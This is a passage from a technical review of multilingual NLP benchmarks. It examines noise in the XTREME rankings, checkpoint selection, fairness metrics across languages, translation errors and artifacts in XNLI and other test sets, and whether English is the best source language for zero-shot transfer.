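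By this estimate, the differences among the top three models in the May 2021 ranking are within the noise, as is VECO 2.0's later lead of 0.3 points over T-ULRv6. Microsoft's leads of 3.5 points in 2020 and 1.7 in 2021 are larger than the noise, as is XLM-R's lead of 8.4 over mBERT. The ranking is reliable for distinguishing one generation of models from the next, but not for ordering similar models.

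### Ways to choose a checkpoint

Hu and colleagues asked teams to tune only on English. Keung and colleagues propose that researchers also publish an oracle score, for which they still fine-tune on English but pick the checkpoint that does best on a development set in the target language. This score shows the best result a run could have achieved and prevents a bad checkpoint from distorting the comparison, but it breaks the zero-shot condition because it uses data in the target language.

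Schmidt and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller XLM-R on English with five seeds per task and compared four ways of getting a final model. Their tests of natural language inference and named entity recognition cover more datasets than XTREME does.

| Final model | Inference | TyDiQA-GoldP | Finding names | Tagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 61.8 | 54.2 | 47.1 | 68.1 |
| Best on English development set | 61.9 | 54.8 | 47.4 | 68.1 |
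| Best on each target language's development set | 62.3 | 56.5 | 51.0 | 68.8 |
| Average of all checkpoints | 62.8 | 54.9 | 49.3 | 68.0 |

Selecting checkpoints on English data was barely better than keeping the last one. Selecting on the target language gained another 3.6 points on the names task, which has many languages and large differences between them. This is partly because a different checkpoint can be picked for each language, so the score does not come from a single model. If XTREME's results on the four matching tasks rose by the same amounts, the overall score would go up by about 0.7 points. A team that selected on target-language data without disclosing it could gain more than the gap between first and third place in May 2021.

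The last row of the table shows the method that Schmidt and colleagues recommend, which needs no development data in any language. It saves k checkpoints θ₁, …, θₖ during fine-tuning and uses their average,

θ̄ = (1/k) Σⱼ θⱼ,

as the parameters of the final model. The averaged model beat selection on English by 0.9 points on inference and 1.9 on names, and made no real difference on the other two tasks. Its results on inference also varied less between seeds. The method works less well on TyDiQA-GoldP, where the English training set is small and the early checkpoints are poor.

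Wu and Dredze reject oracle scores and recommend reporting the mean and variance over several seeds. This preserves the zero-shot condition, but it requires several times as much fine-tuning and measures the instability without reducing it. In XTREME-R, Ruder and colleagues took a middle course and advised teams to develop on a single target language. The other languages remain without labels, but the advice does not specify which language to use, and teams that pick different ones may again get results that are hard to compare. A Spanish development set may also predict performance on Turkish as poorly as an English one does.

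Other proposals replace target-language labels with something easier to get. Chen and Ritter trained a small network to predict which of two fine-tuned models would do better in a language, from the vectors each model produces for unlabelled text in that language. The network learned from other languages, where labelled data showed which model was better. In eight languages that mBERT had not seen in pretraining, including Maori and Quechua, choosing models this way raised F1 for recognising names by 4.7 points over choosing them on English data. Choosing them on 100 labelled sentences in the target language raised it by 7.1 points. Chen and Ritter's method also needs labelled data in the other languages and many fine-tuned models to learn from.

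For tasks in which the model writes text, *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (2023) proposes a different way to choose a checkpoint. Models wrote worse in the target language when their vectors for English and that language were more alike. The method therefore measures this similarity on unlabelled translated sentences and keeps the checkpoint where it is lowest. In Chinese, the chosen checkpoint scored about five points higher than one selected on English on ROUGE-L, which measures how much a text overlaps with a reference text.

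Researchers have not agreed on which development data to use when choosing a model. Schmidt and colleagues found that some studies used English data, some used data in the target language, and some did not explain how they chose. According to Keung and colleagues, *XLM-R*'s developers chose checkpoints using the development sets of all the languages together. *XITE* (2026), which presents a new transfer method, still reports the models that did best on each target language's development set.

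### What an average hides

An average score can mislead, even without noise, if it covers languages that resemble one another. Pikuliak and Šimko (2023), in *Average Is Not Enough*, re-examined published results for finding names in Wikipedia text in 41 languages. A method that transferred from several source languages averaged 64.5, compared with 62.1 for one that trained on a small amount of data in each language. They plotted the differences on a map that places languages with similar grammar and sounds near each other, and found that the transfer method scored higher only within one cluster of related or neighbouring European languages. Every non-European language did better with its own small dataset, as did Greek, Russian and three other European languages not written in the Latin alphabet.

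The transfer method came out ahead on average because Germanic, Italic and Slavic languages made up 55% of the list. Pikuliak and Šimko say they picked this case because the bias is so plain, and they do not expect most papers to be as bad. XTREME has a more varied list, but its scoring formula gives five languages almost half of the weight. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), a review of current practice, warns that multilingual evaluation can still look inclusive while hiding shallow support for many languages.

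Using a different kind of mean does not solve this. Shavrina and Malykh recalculated the top of the XTREME ranking with geometric and harmonic means, which give low scores more weight than the ordinary mean does, and the order stayed the same. But they applied these means to task-group scores that had already been averaged over languages. A separate average for each language family would reveal more, though Pikuliak and Šimko point out that the result can depend on whether languages are grouped by whole families such as Indo-European or by branches such as Slavic. They recommend examining the individual languages with some knowledge of linguistics.

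Choudhury and Deshpande (2021), in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, suggest ranking models by their score in their worst language. If sₗ is a model's score in language l, the rule picks the model with the highest minₗ sₗ. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off members fare. The rule is also useful because nobody knows how much each language should count. Whatever the weights, a model's weighted average can't fall below its lowest score, so the model with the highest minimum is the safest choice.

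On the XTREME results, the rule selects XLM-R for six tasks and MMTE, the translation encoder, for three. The table gives the average score and the score for the worst language on those three tasks. Choudhury and Deshpande's averages for tagging are 1.2 points below those in Hu and colleagues' overview.

| Task | mBERT: average / worst | XLM-R Large: average / worst | MMTE: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
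| Tagging | 70.3 / 41.7 | 72.6 / 15.9 | 72.3 / 43.1 |
| WikiANN | 62.2 / 3.6 | 65.4 / 1.3 | 58.3 / 3.9 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP | 59.7 / 49.3 | 65.1 / 31.9 | 58.1 / 49.9 |

The tagging row supports the rule well. XLM-R and MMTE have nearly the same average, which hides the fact that XLM-R tags only 16% of the words correctly in its worst language. The other two rows show the weakness of relying on one language. On WikiANN, MMTE wins with 3.9 against 3.6 for mBERT, although both scores are useless and MMTE's average is four points lower than mBERT's. On TyDiQA-GoldP, XLM-R's worst score is probably the Korean one, which may come from a fault in extracting the answers. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking such outliers before applying the rule, and recommend publishing alternative rankings next to the one based on averages.

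The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, takes account of every language instead of only the worst. For n languages with mean score s̄ it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n² s̄),

which is zero when all scores are equal and grows as they spread apart. For mBERT in German, Spanish, Vietnamese, Mandarin, Thai and Swahili, G is 0.07 on XNLI and 0.23 on WikiANN, so its ability to find names is much less evenly spread. The coefficient is of no use without the mean, since a model that scored 30 in every language would have a perfect G of zero. Both G and the worst-language rule also assume that a point means the same in every language, which is a safer assumption for XNLI than for tagging or WikiANN, where the test sets differ.

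## Do the test sets measure understanding of the target language?

All 15 versions of XNLI contain the same pairs of sentences, each with a premise to take as true and a hypothesis to judge against it. In English, people wrote each hypothesis with its premise in view. For the other languages, Conneau and colleagues had the premises and hypotheses translated separately, so that the translators could not add context to the hypotheses, and then copied the labels from the English. This procedure can change a pair in ways unrelated to how well a model knows the language.

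### Shared words that disappear

In an invented example, "The committee postponed the meeting until Friday" entails "The committee postponed the meeting". A German translator could write "Der Ausschuss verschob die Sitzung auf Freitag" for the premise and, a few hundred sentences later, "Das Komitee vertagte das Treffen" for the hypothesis. Both translations are correct and the label still holds, but the German sentences share no words, while every word of the English hypothesis occurs in its premise. Models fine-tuned on English inference data tend to predict "entailment" when the sentences share many words, so the translation removes a clue they rely on.

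Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, measured this by giving models training data with the same defect. They machine-translated the English training set into Spanish or Finnish, again one sentence at a time. For some runs they translated the result back into English, producing a paraphrase of every example. The number of examples stayed the same, so a gain could not come from extra data. They fine-tuned XLM-R Large and RoBERTa, an English-only encoder, five times on each version.

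XLM-R averaged 81.0 on XNLI's development set after fine-tuning on the original English data. It averaged 83.2 after fine-tuning on the same data translated into Finnish and back into English, and 83.4 after fine-tuning on the Finnish translation, although Finnish is not an XNLI language. Its score on English did not rise in either case.

Artetxe and colleagues built a test set originally written in Spanish to find out whether the translated data had simply made better models. Native speakers wrote hypotheses for premises from Spanish websites, and professionals translated the 2,490 pairs into English. The table gives XLM-R's accuracy.

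| Fine-tuned on | XNLI: English original | XNLI: Spanish translation | New test: Spanish original | New test: English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| English back-translated through Finnish | 89.7 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Finnish machine translation | 90.4 | 87.1 | 81.1 | 78.3 |

Translated training data helped on the two translated tests but on neither of the originals. On the new test, a model fine-tuned on English did 3.5 points better in Spanish than on the English translation of the same pairs, the reverse of the usual transfer gap.

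The models' predictions are consistent with the explanation that they rely on shared words. Each label makes up a third of XNLI, but after fine-tuning on original English, XLM-R predicted "entailment" for only 27.0% of pairs in the other languages and "neutral" for 37.8%. Artetxe and colleagues corrected this by adding a constant to each label's score before the softmax, chosen so that the predicted shares matched the true ones. This raised average accuracy from 81.0 to 82.4. It added only 0.1 for the model trained on back-translated English, which no longer had this skew.

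Training on back-translated data made the models rely less on shared words, but it did not make them better at inference in general. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.9% to 80.6% on an English test that adds misleading shared words, and lowered it from 72.9% to 56.6% on pairs that depend on recognising opposites.

Combining translated training data with the label correction improved the best published XNLI results by 4.3 points for translate-test (77.8 to 82.1) and 2.8 for zero-shot transfer (80.1 to 82.9). The translate-test model was trained on back-translated English and the zero-shot model on Finnish. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated XNLI's transfer gap and underestimated translate-test. They also revised the usual explanation for translate-train, that a model should learn a task in the language of the test. Training on one Finnish translation had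 worked as well as training on translations into all 14 target languages (82.4 for both, before the label correction).

The effect is much weaker in question answering. Translated training data raised XLM-R's F1 on XQuAD by at most half a point, probably because XQuAD's translators saw the question and the paragraph together and could keep their wording consistent. The effect does appear in tasks with one sentence or document per example. Oh, Ko and Yun (2022), in *Synergy with Translation Artifacts for Training and Inference in Multilingual Tasks*, fine-tuned mBERT on product reviews and news, either as written or after round-trip translation. Scores were 0.5 to 1.6 points higher when the training text matched the test text, with original text for original tests and round-trip text for machine-translated ones.

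### Labels that no longer fit

Some translations are also wrong. Conneau and colleagues found a case where "upright" followed from "standing" in the English, but the Chinese translation said "sitting upright", which contradicted the premise. They considered such cases rare. Two bilingual annotators relabelled 100 examples in each of English and French, and matched the original label for 85% of the English examples and 83% of the French ones.

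French is one of the easier languages to check. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024), in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, had native speakers relabel 200 pairs each in English, Hindi and Urdu, and got a very different result. They then repeated the relabelling with machine translations of the English pairs. The last two columns give XLM-R's accuracy on the full test sets after fine-tuning on English.

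| Language | People, human translation | People, machine translation | XLM-R, human translation | XLM-R, machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 90.5 | – | 89.3 | – |
| Hindi | 66.5 | 80 | 77.2 | 82.1 |
| Urdu | 60 | 71 | 74.0 | 81.8 |

In the English original of one Urdu pair, the premise calls a day "pretty scary" and the hypothesis calls it relaxing, which is a contradiction. The translator translated "pretty scary" as *khoobsoorat*, "beautiful". XLM-R predicted "neutral", which is reasonable for the Urdu sentences, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

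XLM-R matched the official labels more often than native speakers did, by 11 points in Hindi and 14 in Urdu. With 200 pairs, chance accounts for a few points of that gap. The annotators also agreed with each other less in Hindi and Urdu than in English, so their errors may explain some of it. Even so, the model is probably using something other than the meaning of the sentences, possibly crowdworkers' writing habits, since it recovers labels that readers of the language cannot. Conneau and colleagues report that a translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the two strongest signs of a contradiction in every XNLI language, so that clue remains even in a poor translation.

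Agrawal and colleagues also argue that bad translations inflate the transfer gap. With their best training data, the gap was over 7 points on the human translations and 2.7 on text that Google Translate had translated from English into the target language and back. The second gap is too small, because the model was reading English. On machine translations into the target languages, the gap was 4.5 points by their figures. That may still be too small, since machine translation is more literal and so probably keeps more of the shared words. *XNLI 2.0* (2023) also reports considerable mistranslation in the human test sets, and replaces them with Google Translate output, which has the same drawback.

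The problem affects other XTREME tasks less. Agrawal and colleagues found no sign of it in MLQA's Hindi questions, whose translators had seen the sentence containing the answer. In PAWS-X, XLM-R scored 4.9 points higher on machine-translated Korean than on the human translation, and 4.4 points higher in Chinese.

### Do models transfer a language or a shortcut?

To remove the shared words, Rajaee and Monz (2024), in *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, tested models on examples that mix two languages, such as an Arabic premise with a Spanish hypothesis, or a question in one language about a passage in another. They first fine-tuned mBERT, the smaller XLM-R and InfoXLM (whose pretraining included parallel data) on English as usual. The table gives average accuracy, or F1 for XQuAD.

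| Model | XNLI: one language | XNLI: two | PAWS-X: one language | PAWS-X: two | XQuAD: one language | XQuAD: two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 65.7 | 54.5 | 81.4 | 69.2 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| XLM-R (smaller) | 74.2 | 64.8 | 85.7 | 69.2 | 72.0 | 36.8 |
| InfoXLM | 75.4 | 70.3 | 86.2 | 78.0 | 73.8 | 64.5 |

mBERT's loss of accuracy on XNLI was almost entirely on entailment pairs, where accuracy dropped from 61.3 to 22.3. Accuracy on all other pairs rose slightly. On PAWS-X, accuracy dropped from 81.4 to 45.7 on true paraphrases and rose on the rest.

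For question answering, Rajaee and Monz measured how close the words shared by question and passage lie to the answer. If m question words occur in the passage at positions p₁, …, pₘ, and the centre of the answer is at position c, the distance is

d = (1/m) Σᵢ |pᵢ − c|.

A question that shares no words with its passage is given a distance equal to the maximum passage length. The average distance for the 20% of questions on which mBERT scored worst was about twice that for the 20% on which it scored best, and the pattern held across languages.

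They also fine-tuned mBERT on English examples with the words in random order and tested it on normal text. XNLI accuracy fell only from 65.7 to 63.8. The XQuAD score fell from 64.4 to 62.8, though they shuffled only the questions for that task. PAWS-X accuracy fell from 81.4 to 55.4, which is close to chance.

Rajaee and Monz conclude that models mostly transfer quirks of the datasets between languages rather than knowledge of language, especially for languages with little pretraining text. The evidence supports part of this conclusion. The collapse in performance on entailment pairs agrees with Artetxe and colleagues' findings, and the shuffling experiment shows that a model can do well on XNLI and XQuAD without learning anything about word order from the training examples.

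These results do not show that the models know little of the target language. Words in random order still have meanings, and a model that uses "never" as a clue in Swahili has to recognise the Swahili for "never". It may also have learned Swahili grammar in pretraining. Shuffling lowered mBERT's score by only 3.6 points in English too, so the experiment is evidence of a weakness in XNLI as a task more than of a failure of transfer. The distance measure has a similar limitation, because a human reader might also sensibly start by looking for words from the question, and Rajaee and Monz themselves say that relying on overlap is not simply a shortcut.

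A model can also score low on mixed-language pairs because it keeps the two languages apart, even if it understands each sentence well. mBERT and XLM-R learned from text in one language at a time, and XTREME-R's retrieval tasks showed that they partly separate their languages. InfoXLM, which had seen sentences paired with their translations, lost less than half as much as mBERT on XNLI. To rule out unfamiliarity with mixed pairs, Rajaee and Monz fine-tuned mBERT on them. Its accuracy rose from 64.1 to 75.9 on Arabic premises with English hypotheses, but fell from 56.5 to 39.2 with the languages swapped. The remedy did not generalise, so the cause of the original drop remains undecided.

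PAWS-X is the best evidence against the strong conclusion that the test sets do not measure understanding of the target language. The sentences in each pair share most of their words, and training on shuffled data is useless for the task, yet mBERT averaged 81.4 with normal training. Rajaee and Monz suggest reporting the score from shuffled training, or from another simple baseline, next to the normal score. mBERT's margin over shuffled training is 26.0 points on PAWS-X and 1.9 on XNLI.

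### The machine-translated extra tests

The same questions apply to the extra versions of XNLI and XQuAD that Hu and colleagues made by machine translation. They compared these with the human translations in the languages that have both. mBERT averaged 66.7 on the machine-translated XNLI and 64.3 on the human one, while its F1 on XQuAD was 3.0 points lower on the machine translations. Hu and colleagues say the machine-translated sets overestimate mBERT's true performance on XNLI and underestimate it on XQuAD, but judge them a useful proxy.

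Calling the 2.4-point excess on XNLI an "overestimate" assumes that the human translations are right. The excess was largest in Urdu (7.3 points) and Hindi (6.2), which together account for 40% of it. These are also the two languages in which native speakers could not recover the labels, so part of the excess probably comes from official scores that are too low.

The extra machine-translated sets are least suitable for judging models trained on translations. The translate-train version of mBERT scored 4.0 F1 points higher on the machine-translated XQuAD than on the human-translated one. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to exploit translationese, the features that distinguish translated text from text originally written in a language. Most of the difference comes from Thai, where its F1 was 79.5 on machine translations and 36.9 on human ones. Without Thai, translate-train mBERT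 scored equally well on both versions, while zero-shot mBERT scored 3.1 points lower on the machine translations. Training on translations thus seems to give an advantage of about three points on a translated test.

The check covers only 14 languages for XNLI and ten for XQuAD. The quality of the translations is therefore unknown in Yoruba and Burmese, where a check would matter most because they had no test of this kind before.

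### Labels that nobody checked

WikiANN's text is not translated, but software assigned its labels. In *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages*, Lignos, Holley and colleagues (2022) found that the English part labels "Independently released" and "If I were a boy" as organisations, "were promoted" as a location, and "Artavasdes II, who served as" as a person. They identified hundreds of such errors, which they note is less than 1% of the English data.

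Their figures for African languages are more worrying. In the full collection, from which XTREME's test sets are sampled, 66% of the Yoruba "sentences" and 41% of the Swahili ones consist only of a single name. Recognising a name on its own is a different task from finding one in a sentence. XTREME also uses a version with artificially balanced numbers of people, places and organisations, although most languages in the full collection mention places far more often.

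Lignos and colleagues then tested whether WikiANN's labels help on human-annotated text. They fine-tuned XLM-R on African news with and without WikiANN data in the same language, ten times each. Adding WikiANN lowered F1 by an average of 0.49 over seven languages and produced no statistically significant gain in any of them. Adding human-annotated news in other African languages raised F1 in nine languages out of ten. This contrast suggests that WikiANN's labels are noisy, though differences in style between news and Wikipedia may explain some of it. *Developing a Named Entity Recognition Dataset for Tagalog* (2023) reports a similar problem in another XTREME language, where relabelling the Tagalog test set by hand revealed a large gap between the automatic labels and the corrected ones.

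A high WikiANN score shows that a model reproduces the output of the labelling software, which is only indirect evidence that it finds names as a reader would. XTREME has no other test for Burmese. Lignos and colleagues still consider WikiANN better than nothing for languages without annotated names.

### Questions written in the language itself

TyDiQA-GoldP avoids both translation and automatic labels. Its question writers saw only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked whatever they were curious to know after reading them. Someone who read "Apple is a fruit" might ask which disease Steve Jobs died of. Because the writers had not seen the answers, they could not copy wording from them.

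*TyDi QA* also argues that translated text stays close to English in word order, tone and subject matter. One of its Bengali questions asks about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that an English dataset would hardly mention. A Bengali test translated from English may therefore make transfer from English look better than it is, but Artetxe and colleagues argue that translation makes transfer look worse. Both can be right, since familiar subjects make a translated test easier and losing shared words makes it harder. Which effect is larger will depend on the task and on how the translators worked.

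Translation can also hide differences in how people judge a text. Conneau and colleagues cite a study in which annotators often gave an Arabic sentence and its English translation different sentiment labels, mostly for cultural reasons, and they accept that XNLI cannot capture such differences.

### The case for parallel tests

Defenders of translated tests reply that only these tests allow a direct comparison between languages, since TyDi QA's questions differ from one language to the next. Translation also costs less than finding and training annotators for each language, and it lets one experienced group of workers write all the examples.

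The argument for comparing scores directly across languages is strong for French or Spanish, where the translations are good. For Urdu and Swahili the comparison only appears direct, because a worse translation lowers the score just as a worse model does. Comparing zero-shot models with each other is safer, since all of them are tested on the same faulty sentence pairs, but a model trained on translations has an advantage over zero-shot models.

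The problem also affects newer tests. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found a consistent gap between English and other languages on MGSM, a standard multilingual maths test. The gap mostly disappeared once the researchers had dealt with translation errors in the data and details of the scoring. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) links translation errors to lower accuracy, even after allowing for whether the model answers the English original correctly. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) warns that translating parts of an item without context produces inconsistencies, as happened with XNLI, particularly in languages with fewer resources.

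Even a perfectly translated test may measure something other than understanding of the language. According to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), most errors by current models on multilingual tests come from faulty reasoning or missing facts. In over 96% of the errors on one general-knowledge test in Bengali and Chinese, the models understood the question but lacked the knowledge to answer it.

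To keep tests parallel without favouring English, Artetxe and colleagues recommend writing the examples in another language and translating them into English and the rest, or at least translating whole documents at a time. *XLGoBench* (2026) avoids free translation by generating the same puzzles in each language from templates. Models solved nearly all the easy puzzles in every language, which suggests that the wording was clear. Gaps between languages appeared only as the puzzles became more complex, and were largest in Tamil and Telugu. Templates work for puzzles with a fixed form, but they cannot supply the varied sentences that XNLI took from fiction, letters and telephone calls.

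## Is English the best language to train on?

Hu and colleagues, who designed XTREME, wrote that English is "not generally the best source language" for every target. They still used it as the source because most multilingual evaluation already did, training data in other languages was lacking, and using one source language saved computation.

The argument that other languages lack training data applies to four of the seven tasks that involve fine-tuning. The other three (part-of-speech tagging, WikiANN and TyDiQA-GoldP) have training data in many languages, but the zero-shot setting uses only the English data. Turc and colleagues object that XTREME and its rival XGLUE cut such training sets down to English, and that researchers then adopted English without checking the alternatives. They ask which language a team should choose if it can pay for labelled data in only one and does not know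 which languages its users will speak.

### Relative zero-shot ability

To compare sources, Turc and colleagues define the relative zero-shot ability of a source language S for a target language T as

Z(S → T) = E(Mˢ, T) / E(Mᵀ, T),

where Mˢ is the model after fine-tuning on S, Mᵀ is the same pretrained model after fine-tuning on T, and E(M, T) is the score of model M on the test in T. They multiply the result by 100. A value of 100 means that training data in S worked as well as training data in T.

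When mBERT is fine-tuned on English XNLI data, its score on Thai is 80.5% of what it would be after fine-tuning on Thai (a relative ability of 80.5). Fine-tuning on the same data machine-translated into German raises this to 86.3%. Hu and colleagues' English-trained mBERT scored 54.1 in Thai, which suggests accuracies of roughly 67 for a Thai-trained model and 58 for a German-trained one.

Turc and colleagues reject XTREME's transfer gap for comparing source languages because it also depends on the model's score in the source language. In a hypothetical case, a model fine-tuned on English scores 80 in English and 60 in other languages, while one fine-tuned on German scores 72 in German and 58 in other languages. The gaps are 20 and 14, so German looks like the better source even though it gives worse results in the other languages.

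The transfer gap is also not adjusted for how hard the task is in each target language. mBERT scored 80.8 on XNLI in English, 27 points above its Thai score. If a model trained on Thai data scored only 67 in Thai, about half of that difference would remain.

Relative ability also has a weakness, because it needs a model fine-tuned in every target language. For XNLI, the only training data outside English are machine translations, so a bad translation lowers the denominator. For example, mBERT fine-tuned on Hindi has a relative ability of 102.2 for Urdu, which means it did better on the Urdu test than mBERT fine-tuned on Urdu. A low denominator cannot change which source language scores highest for Urdu, since the denominator is the same for all of them, but it affects how much Urdu counts in an average over languages.

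### German and Russian against English

Turc and colleagues tested mBERT and mT5-Base, whose encoder is about the size of mBERT. They fine-tuned each model separately on every language of XNLI and PAWS-X. For question answering they used only English, German and Russian, with their own translations of the SQuAD training questions. The table gives each source language's average advantage over English, in points of relative ability for XNLI and PAWS-X and in F1 for XQuAD, for which they did not train a model in every target language. The XQuAD averages cover the eight languages that never served as a source.

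| Task and model | English | German | Russian | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, mBERT | 91.3 | +2.0 | +1.6 | German |
| XNLI, mT5 | 95.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 | Bulgarian (+3.0) |
| PAWS-X, mBERT | 96.4 | +1.3 | – | German |
| PAWS-X, mT5 | 97.7 | +1.0 | – | Chinese and Korean (+1.8 each) |
| XQuAD, mBERT | 55.6 | +0.5 | +2.8 | Russian |
| XQuAD, mT5 | 65.1 | −3.0 | −4.2 | English |

Another language beat English in five of the six settings. The advantages are small, and the result for any one language could be luck. Training on German beat training on English by about four points of accuracy on Thai, but Keung and colleagues saw mBERT's Thai score vary by 4.3 points with the random seed alone. The agreement across languages is more convincing. Across the 13 XNLI languages other than English and German, training on German beat training on English in 12 with mBERT and in all 13 with mT5.

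The exception with mBERT was Swahili, for which English was the best foreign source. With mT5, English was close to the worst source for Swahili, so the best source depends on the model as well as the target. Urdu was 11.4 points behind English on average as a source for mBERT, but only 0.7 behind for mT5. Turc and colleagues think the difference may be due to mT5's more comprehensive pretraining text.

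### Language or translation?

Training on German gave better results on XNLI than training on English, although the German data are a machine translation of the English data. Turc and colleagues caution that translation could make comparisons between source languages misleading, since languages with good translation systems might only look like better sources, and errors in the translated text might help by reducing overfitting.

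To check the second possibility, Turc and colleagues trained on XNLI's test set, since professionals had translated it into every language, and evaluated on the development set. They then compared the results with those from their own machine translations of the same pairs. Training on German beat training on English by 1.2 points with human translations and 0.6 with machine translations, Spanish by 1.5 and 1.4, and Russian by 0.6 and 0.7. The same eight languages beat English with both kinds of translation. They conclude that helpful side effects of machine translation do not explain why English did worse.

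The check does not rule out side effects common to human and machine translation, such as the loss of shared words that Artetxe and colleagues found in XNLI. In their experiments, translating the English training data into Finnish and back raised XLM-R's accuracy by 2.2 points, more than the roughly 1.4 points mBERT gained from training on German instead of English. Turc and colleagues did not include back-translated English, so their XNLI results cannot separate the benefit of German from the benefit of any translated text.

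Translating an English training set into German or Russian before fine-tuning, as they advise, is easy and probably does raise scores on XNLI. But the gains that Artetxe and colleagues measured disappeared on test pairs first written in Spanish. If German's advantage has the same cause, people who write to the system in their own words would see little of it.

Fine-tuning on Russian raised mBERT's F1 in Thai on XQuAD from 36.3 to 44.5. This result is harder to attribute to translated training data, which made almost no difference on XQuAD in Artetxe and colleagues' experiments.

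### Why English won with mT5

With mT5, English was clearly the best source for question answering. mT5 writes its answer instead of marking a span in the passage, and it sometimes accidentally translates the answer, which counts as an error. XQuAD also contains answers that its translators left in English. In Greek, 9.4% of the answers consist only of unaccented Latin characters (such as "Lady Gaga"), the highest share among the languages with non-Latin scripts. Greek scores also fell the most when Turc and colleagues replaced English with German (−7.0) or Russian (−9.5).

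They then machine-translated TyDi QA's 6,800 original Finnish questions into English, German and Russian, so that all three languages had translated training data. English won by more than before. On average across the languages that were not sources, German was 4.8 points behind and Russian 10.2. A set of 14,000 Arabic questions gave similar results. English's advantage therefore had not come from having original rather than translated text. The count of five out of six excludes these experiments, so it somewhat overstates how well the alternatives to English did.

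Pretraining affected the results. Turc and colleagues trained another mT5 on 32 billion tokens instead of one trillion, with equal amounts of text from each language. With this model, Russian beat English as a source language by 1.6 points on XQuAD, and German beat English by 0.5.

For a benchmark, the most important consequence is that the choice of source language can change the gap between two models' scores. These are the average F1 scores on XQuAD in the same eight languages.

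| Model | Fine-tuned on English | On German | On Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 55.6 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| mT5, 32 billion tokens | 58.9 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
| mT5, one trillion tokens | 65.1 | 62.1 | 60.9 |

The models rank in the same order in each column, but the fully trained mT5 leads the smaller-scale version by 6.2 points with English as the source and by only 0.4 with Russian. If a benchmark had used Russian as the source, 30 times as much pretraining text would have seemed to hardly matter for this task.

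### Choosing a source for each target

A team that knows its target language can look for the source that suits it best. Hu and colleagues conceded that English is often not the best source, citing *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which treats the choice as a ranking problem. Lin and colleagues first train a model for every pairing of source and target in a collection of languages, which takes a lot of computation. A second program then learns from the results to predict how sources will rank for a new target. It uses six distances between languages, such as geographical distance and distance in the family tree, along with facts about the data, such as the size of each training set and the number of words the sets share.

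Lin and colleagues measured how well their method's top three recommended source languages matched the true ranking, on a scale where 100 is perfect. For tagging, their method scored 28.9 and the best single criterion scored 15.7. For grammatical parsing, the scores were 65.0 and 52.3. Choosthe closest relative or neighbour could give poor results. For translation from Bengali, the three geographically nearest languages (Burmese, Hindi and Marathi) ranked 30th, 27th and 41st as sources, while the best were Hungarian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Lin and colleagues suggest that Hungarian and Turkish helped many languages partly because they had a lot of data, and the size of the training set was among the most useful features for both translation and tagging. The results are good evidence that closeness alone is a poor guide to choosing a source language. They are weaker evidence about XTREME's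 zero-shot setting, because Lin and colleagues did not use pretrained multilingual models and, for translation, added the source data to the data the target language already had.

English was also the default in earlier work on word vectors. To put several languages' vectors in one space, researchers usually kept one language fixed as the hub and rotated the others to match it. Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2019), in *Should All Cross-Lingual Embeddings Speak English?*, tried each of ten languages as the hub and measured how often a word's nearest neighbour in another language was its correct translation. The average was 36.0% when the hub was always English and 37.3% with the best hub for each pair of languages. English was the best hub for 17 of the 90 pairs, none of which involved translation out of English.

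The difference of 1.3 points is an upper limit on what a better choice could gain, because the best hub is known only after the test. The difference can be much larger for individual pairs. With only two distant languages, the choice of which one to keep fixed could change the result by more than ten points. Graham Neubig co-wrote this paper, Lin and colleagues' paper and *XTREME*, so the benchmark's designers knew the case against English well.

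Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, repeated the comparison with XLM-R and mT5 on ten tasks. For each target, they calculated how far the chosen source falls short of the best one:

loss = 100 × (p_best − p_chosen) / p_best,

where p is the score in the target language. The table compares always choosing English with choosing the closest language by an average of six distances.

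| Task | XLM-R: English | XLM-R: closest language | mT5: English | mT5: closest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 24.8 | 15.7 | 32.8 | 30.3 |
| WikiANN | 21.8 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 13.0 | 27.9 | 19.9 | 15.9 |
| Topic classification (Taxi1500) | 44.9 | 29.9 | 57.2 | 34.7 |

English was the worse choice in seven of these eight comparisons, but the closest language was often a poor choice too. For XLM-R on XNLI, the source hardly mattered, since the closest language scored within 1.3% of the best source on average. With mT5, English beat the sources chosen by every rule on both XNLI and XQuAD. The XQuAD result agrees with Turc and colleagues. The XNLI result seems to contradict them, but they tested whether one fixed language could beat English across all targets, while Ng and colleagues chose a source for each target separately.

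The loss from training on English was greatest for under-represented languages. Ng and colleagues found that it was 20 points higher for them than for languages with plenty of data when using XLM-R, and 32 points higher with mT5. Part of this gap comes from the formula for the loss, which makes the same shortfall look larger when scores are low. In plain score points, the difference was 4.8.

Looking for an alternative to English also takes a lot of computing time. For tagging with XLM-R, a team that tried source languages starting with the closest would have to try 18 to have an 86% chance of including one within 5% of the best. This supports Hu and colleagues' argument for a single source, but it does not show that the source should be English.

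### Unequal directions and unequal training sets

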